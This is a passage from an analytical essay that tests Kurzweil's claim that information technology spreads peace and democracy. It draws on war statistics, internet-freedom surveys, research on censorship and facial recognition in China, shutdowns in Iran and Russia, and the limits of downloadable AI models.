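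Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this objection formally in 2016, using records of wars over two thousand years. They found no statistical basis for saying that the risk has changed, and concluded that the average violence in the record probably understates the true average because the worst possible events have not yet happened. Aaron Clauset reached a similar but milder conclusion in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

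Near-misses make the record even harder to interpret. Under an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, a commenter signing as the anthropologist Scott Atran says that forecasts must include the risk of nuclear war as well as the wars that happened. The commenter reports that participants in the Cuban missile crisis put the chance of nuclear war at about 20 percent. The comment also compares a huge war to rolling two ones with a pair of dice, a 1 in 36 chance, and notes that even 100 rolls without that result would not prove the dice unfair at the usual 5 percent threshold. The arithmetic is right, since fair dice would produce such a run about 6 percent of the time.

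Pinker replied to Taleb in 2012, in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He pointed out that his book discusses heavy-tailed distributions at length and never says that a great war has become impossible, and he said that his argument covers many kinds of violence besides war. His reply is a good answer for homicide, judicial torture and slavery. A modern murder rate adds up thousands of small, mostly separate events, so no single killing can change it much.

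Some statistical work also supports him on war. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, analyzed the same kind of data as Clauset but looked for a point at which the distribution of battle deaths changed. They found evidence of a change for the better, most likely around 1950. The studies disagree partly because, with fewer than a hundred wars to analyze, the results depend heavily on the method. It is reasonable to believe that great-power war has become less likely, since nuclear weapons and trade give leaders strong reasons to avoid it. The years without such a war are weak evidence by themselves, and they cannot show that communication technology was responsible. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune mentions nuclear deterrence and American dominance among the rival explanations, and neither has much to do with the free exchange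 of information.

### Powerful individuals and people living through change

In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), Schneier accepts that violence has declined over the long term. But he worries that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He thinks the average trend is roughly linear and the danger may grow exponentially. If so, anyone who expects Pinker's trends to continue is assuming that this danger will not outpace the decline in violence.

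A simple calculation shows why he is concerned. Suppose all eight billion people in the world had access to a weapon that could kill millions, and each had a one in ten billion chance of using it in a given year. There would be a 55 percent chance that somebody used it that year. Almost everyone could be peaceful, and the average murder rate could be falling, until the attack. The calculation assumes the worst case, with universal access and no defense, but it shows that a low average rate of violence offers little protection against this danger.

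This objection is particularly hard for Kurzweil to dismiss because he predicts the same exponential growth that Schneier fears. He does take the danger seriously. He told the Council that new technologies bring existential risks, and his 2024 book has a chapter called "Peril". But he argues that better technology will also strengthen defenses. As evidence that guidelines work, he said in 2017 that abuse of biotechnology had so far harmed nobody. This repeats the argument from the long peace, but relies on a shorter record. The anthrax letters of 2001 also arguably count against his claim. They killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a single scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them.

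Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2024, also accepts the long trends but says they do not matter for most people living in highly disruptive times. If European homicide takes 130 years to halve, nobody will see it happen, while a war or a lost job can ruin someone's life within months. This limits what Pinker's figures can justify, even if they are right, because a gain to later generations does not compensate people who are harmed now. Huminski adds that if change speeds up as Kurzweil expects, societies will have less time to adjust than in the past. The past recoveries Kurzweil relies on would then be a poor guide.

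### Conflict and democracy when the book appeared

War has increased since the low point Pinker described. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the year Kurzweil's book came out, more than in any other year since its series began in 1946. Using Uppsala's data, the Peace Research Institute Oslo put battle deaths that year at about 129,000. That is about 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, five times Pinker's figure for 2005. The rate is still well below that of the Korean War, and the increase does not change the comparison with prehistory or the Middle Ages.

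The reversal in democracy is broader. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) wrote that two-thirds of the world's countries, with two-thirds of its people, were democratic. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, with 72 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since V-Dem classes India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, as an autocracy that holds elections. But V-Dem's own series, which applies one method throughout, shows that by 2024 the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen back to where it was in 1985.

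Honigmann (2024) reviewed the book in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*. He reported Kurzweil as saying that democracy was becoming more embedded, and added that the previous two years had reversed this trend. V-Dem's figures, however, had been falling for more than a decade.

These years are a fair test of the causal claim, because Kurzweil himself measured the growth of the supposed cause. He writes in the introduction that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when his 2005 book appeared. Smartphones and social media reached most of humanity in the same period. If information technology were the main driver of peace and democracy, both should have improved fastest in these years. Instead the rate of battle deaths rose and democracy declined. Kurzweil can reply that twenty years is short, that 2005 was an unusually quiet year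 and that other forces pushed the opposite way. All of this may be true, but then those other forces outweighed an 11,200-fold improvement in the technology.

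## Surveillance, censorship and AI in authoritarian states

Democracy may have declined while networks spread partly because governments learned to use the networks too. Kurzweil's political argument assumes that networked technology stays decentralized, with no central point from which a state could control it. In his 2005 talk, he called the internet the classic example of a decentralized system and said nobody had taken down "even a portion of it". This was already wrong, because the king of Nepal had cut off his country's internet and telephone connections when he seized power that February.

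### Open access and central control

People can send messages without controlling the system that carries them. When a protester posts a video, her phone sends it by radio to a mobile operator. The operator passes it through its own cables, and often through an international link, to a computer owned by a company such as Meta. She can make the video without anyone's permission, but the operator can usually see which service she is contacting and can refuse to connect her, and the company can keep a record of what she posted. A government that can give either of them orders can watch or block millions of people without touching their phones.

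Engineers designed the internet so that data could travel around a broken link, but this only helps if there is another route. Kyrgyzstan's government has removed the other routes for international traffic. A July 2025 decree required every provider to send that traffic through ElKat, a company the state had nationalized that month, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by the American democracy organization Freedom House. People in Kyrgyzstan can still read and post, but the government can now monitor and filter their foreign traffic at a single company, whereas Soviet officials had to guard each photocopier separately.

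Governments can also link what people write online to their real names. China has required users to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. In April 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would make social media users prove their age through a government identity portal. The bill was still awaiting full approval at the end of May. It would connect every account to a known person, and Turkish police routinely arrest people for what they post.

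Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that electronic communication would leave "a highly detailed trail of every person's every move" within ten years. In his 2010 essay, he graded the prediction correct and noted that Iran and China were using the internet to monitor private communications. He did not ask whether this monitoring weakened the democratizing effect he claimed in the essay's overview. He was encouraged that encryption, which can protect privacy, had advanced faster than decryption.

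Encryption works well against a government that intercepts messages, but less well against one that seizes the phone or refuses to carry the traffic. Many Russians get around censorship with virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer, often abroad. Checking for VPNs and barring their users does not require breaking that encryption. In March 2026, according to Vesteinsson, the Russian authorities reportedly told internet providers to bar VPN users. Researchers soon found that many mainstream Russian services were checking their users for signs of VPNs.

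### Selective censorship

In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked "cyber-utopianism", the belief that the internet favors freedom. He mainly criticized Western politicians and journalists who expected blogs and Twitter to undermine dictators. Morozov argued that authoritarian governments also use the internet for propaganda and surveillance. After the 2009 protests in Iran, for example, the authorities put photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. He also doubted that people with open internet access would use it much for politics. He cited research finding that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with the regime than those around Dresden, who could not.

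Morozov argued that the dictator's dilemma was a false choice. He expected censorship to become personalized, so that a government could let an investment banker open a page but block it for a political activist.

Kurzweil remarked in 2005 that China censored its millions of blogs only narrowly, which works as an early reply to this kind of argument. He was largely right about the censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed this in 2013 by collecting Chinese social media posts before the censors could reach them and checking later which had disappeared. The censors left up a great deal of harsh criticism of officials. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring crowds together, and deleted even those that supported the government.

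Complaints about a corrupt mayor are useful to his superiors in Beijing, but messages telling people where to meet are dangerous to them. If the censors can remove messages about where to meet, they can tolerate millions of blogs. This undermines Kurzweil's conclusion that blogging was still democratizing.

### Harari and the "naive view of information"

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari criticizes Kurzweil by name and gives *The Singularity Is Nearer* as an example of what he calls the naive view of information. This view holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. It also holds that networks built on lies eventually lose to more honest rivals, and that the cure for bad information is more information. Harari quotes the book's claim that information technology creates "a virtuous circle advancing nearly every aspect of human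 well-being". He also quotes Reagan's 1989 London lecture and an 1858 editorial's claim that old hostilities could not survive the telegraph.

Harari answers that Nazism and Stalinism rested on delusions but were still two of the strongest networks people have ever built. Stalin won the Second World War, and Harari thinks the Soviet leaders who followed him had a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War. If so, the Soviet collapse was less inevitable than Kurzweil suggests.

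The label fits Kurzweil's 2005 remark that any one blogger might be very unreliable, but that the truth could emerge within hours from the exchanges among 20 million blogs. It does not fit his 1990 warning that computers could serve totalitarian control. Harari also concedes that more information has often helped, and his best example supports Kurzweil. Only about half of German children reached the age of fifteen in the late 1790s, while 95.6 percent of children worldwide did by 2020, an improvement that would have been impossible without shared medical data. But better data on dissidents may help only the police, while better data on a disease tends to help whoever collects it, because almost everyone wants children to survive.

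### What mobile networks did to protest and trust

Two large studies support Kurzweil. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei combined maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests happened. They found that mobile phones increased protest, but only during economic downturns. They argue that phones make people respond more to bad economic conditions and to their neighbors' decisions to join in. Someone unwilling to march alone may go if he hears that his neighbors are going.

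The second study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. The surveys asked whether people had confidence in the government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread. The study matched the answers to maps of 3G, the mobile technology that brought usable internet access to most phones. On average, government approval fell as 3G arrived. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television, as one would expect if people were learning things their government had hidden.

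Simply comparing places with and without coverage would be misleading, because operators build first in richer areas. Both teams therefore used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of mobile networks. Lightning is unlikely to affect trust or protest in other ways, so differences between stormy and calm regions are better evidence of the networks' effects.

However, Guriev and his coauthors found no fall in approval where governments censored the internet, as Morozov's argument would predict. Kurzweil's mechanism therefore worked only where the state did not block it. The result may partly reflect fear, since people in a censored country have more reason to hide their disapproval from a survey interviewer. But the result is hard to explain if connecting people is enough to weaken a government.

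People can also lose trust in their government without their country becoming more democratic. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised government approval in the few least corrupt countries. In 81 parliamentary elections across 30 European countries, it reduced votes for governing parties and helped anti-establishment populist parties, but not other opposition parties. Mobile internet seems to hurt corrupt incumbents, which is a narrower claim than Kurzweil's and leaves open who replaces them.

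### Facial recognition and the cost of watching

Before AI, governments could often collect more information than they could use. In his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argued that democracies beat dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were better at processing information. He thinks AI could reverse this advantage because it can process enormous amounts of information in one place and works better the more it has.

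An example shows how the cost changes. Suppose 50 million people each send 20 messages a day, for a total of one billion. If a human censor can read 5,000 messages a day, the government needs 200,000 censors to read them all. If a language model can check a message for a hundredth of a cent, checking them all costs $100,000 a day, and Kurzweil's own law implies that the price will keep falling.

Freedom House warned that AI was making surveillance and disinformation faster, cheaper and more effective, the Taipei Times reported in 2023. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, prepared for a language model that flags sensitive content such as complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The leak did not show who was using the system or how well it worked.

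The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from facial recognition, an older technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in China. They used a database of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government purchasing contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. The police later hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

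The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, which would distort a direct comparison of unrest in places with more and less AI. Some weather makes protest more likely, and police cannot control it. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI than in those whose police had less. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, so a generally richer or more modern local government is an unlikely explanation.

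These results also count against Kurzweil's "hopeful note" of 1990, that oppressive societies would struggle to provide the incentives for developing computers. Chinese AI firms were producing about 49 percent more software two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Some of the additional software was for commercial customers, and the firms were three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that the contracts give firms access to government data, which they can use to train other products.

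Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They also describe the new software as mostly small inventions, so Kurzweil could still argue that large ones need freedom. Their record of unrest stops in 2020 and depends on news reports, which the Chinese government can suppress. Still, the study is strong evidence that a dictatorship's spending on political control can also produce technical progress.

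Harari's larger claim, that AI could make dictatorships more efficient than democracies, has much less support. Soviet factory managers lied to planners about how much they could produce, and an AI system that receives false figures will plan badly too. People who know the state is watching also hide what they think. So far, AI has probably helped authoritarian governments more with policing their citizens than with running their economies.

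### Internet freedom in 2025 and 2026

In *Freedom on the Net 2025*, Vesteinsson and Baker recall that in 2011 many people were optimistic that information technology would support democratic movements. According to Vesteinsson, global internet freedom has since declined, and has now fallen for sixteen consecutive years. Between June 2025 and May 2026, it declined in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in 8. The year before, it declined in 27 of 72 and improved in 17 (Freedom House, *Freedom on the Net 2025*, 2025).

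Only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free, according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). This figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because Freedom House left out 34 countries it used to cover.

The scores also measure how free the internet is, not its effect on freedom. A villager who gets a censored smartphone may know far more about the world than she did with only state television, even if her country's score falls that year. Networks could therefore have made people better informed overall despite sixteen years of declining scores. But the decline contradicts the idea that governments would find the internet harder to control as it grew.

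Iran is the most extreme recent case. In January 2026, Iranians organized protests across the country, partly through social media. The authorities killed thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 30,000, and shut down nearly all internet access for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the authorities cut most of the population off again for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. They also jammed signals from Starlink, a satellite service that can connect people without a local operator.

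By May, Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that gave access to the global internet. These cost five times as much as ordinary service, and buyers had to agree to surveillance. This is close to the personal censorship Morozov expected, and it is one of the arrangements Kurzweil overlooked in 1990.

Russia is building a different version. Since September 2025, it has kept a list of approved services, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max, that providers should keep running when they shut off everything else. Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days in March 2026. During short shutdowns around the Victory Day holiday that May, people reported that even approved sites were unavailable.

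Kurzweil could fairly cite these shutdowns as evidence for his dilemma. A government that disconnects its own capital must be afraid of what people will do online, and the shutdown costs it business. But the Russian and Iranian governments have accepted this cost and are trying to reduce it by choosing who and what stays connected. The dilemma makes repression more expensive, but it doesn't force these governments to choose between openness and decline.

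Shutdowns can also fail to keep a government in power. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh cut connections during the 2024 uprising, and protesters overthrew it anyway. Bangladesh has since had the largest improvement in Freedom House's internet freedom survey for two years in a row, and its first year without a shutdown since 2016. As under Gorbachev, much of the online freedom came after the political change. But the interim government also used some of its predecessor's methods. By May 2026, more than 280 journalists faced politicized charges.

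### Who will control AI

Kurzweil's answer to concentrated power has been open, cheap technology. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, Nicholas Thompson asked whether governments should make companies share their data or build a public alternative. Kurzweil said that open-source data and algorithms were generally a good idea, and that Google had put all its AI algorithms in the public domain with TensorFlow. He added that privacy was critical and that so much power could lead to abuses even when people had good intentions.

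TensorFlow is free software that anyone can use to build and train AI systems. But Google did not give away all the data behind its own systems or the data centers that ran them, so few others could afford to build the same things.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil has a broader hope, for a world where "the powers of AI are equally distributed". David Honigmann quotes this in his review and argues that the optimistic case fails here, calling Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil dismisses the fear that wealthy elites would hoard the gains as a misunderstanding, and Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any of the wealthy elite. The criticism is fair, because somebody with power has to carry out equal distribution, often against their own interest.

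Kurzweil has an economic argument that technology spreads by itself. In 2005 he said that new technologies are expensive and work badly at first, and take about ten years to become cheap and good. He expected this delay to shrink to five years and then to two or three. His example was AIDS drugs, whose price in poor countries had fallen from $20,000 per patient per year to about $100.

Falling computing prices make people better off, but they do not equalize power. If a security agency spends $1 billion on computing and an opposition group spends $10,000, the agency gets 100,000 times as much. If the price halves, both can buy twice as much and the ratio stays the same. That ratio matters a great deal for tasks like tracking faces through a city, where the side with more data and computers wins, and less for encryption, where defense takes much less computing than attack.

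Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, fits the decentralization premise badly. Training one takes a large data center full of specialized chips, which only a few companies and governments can afford. Most people use the model on the company's computers. Unlike a photocopier's manufacturer, the company can record their questions and refuse to answer some of them, and a government can order it to do both.

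Once people have copied a freely downloadable model onto their own machines, they can alter it, and the developer cannot watch how they use it or take it back. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, avoided questions about the Tiananmen killings. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer them and released the new version for anyone to download.

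Downloadable AI models such as DeepSeek's R1 are the best current example of the decentralization Kurzweil has in mind, but they have limits. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. At one byte each, they need about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Smaller models run on a laptop but are less capable. Police can also download any of these models and use them to read other people's messages.

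A downloaded model also cannot replace a connection to other people. During the Iranian blackout, someone with a model on a laptop could have used it to learn how to treat a wound, but not to find out where the security forces were or whether the neighbors were going out to protest.
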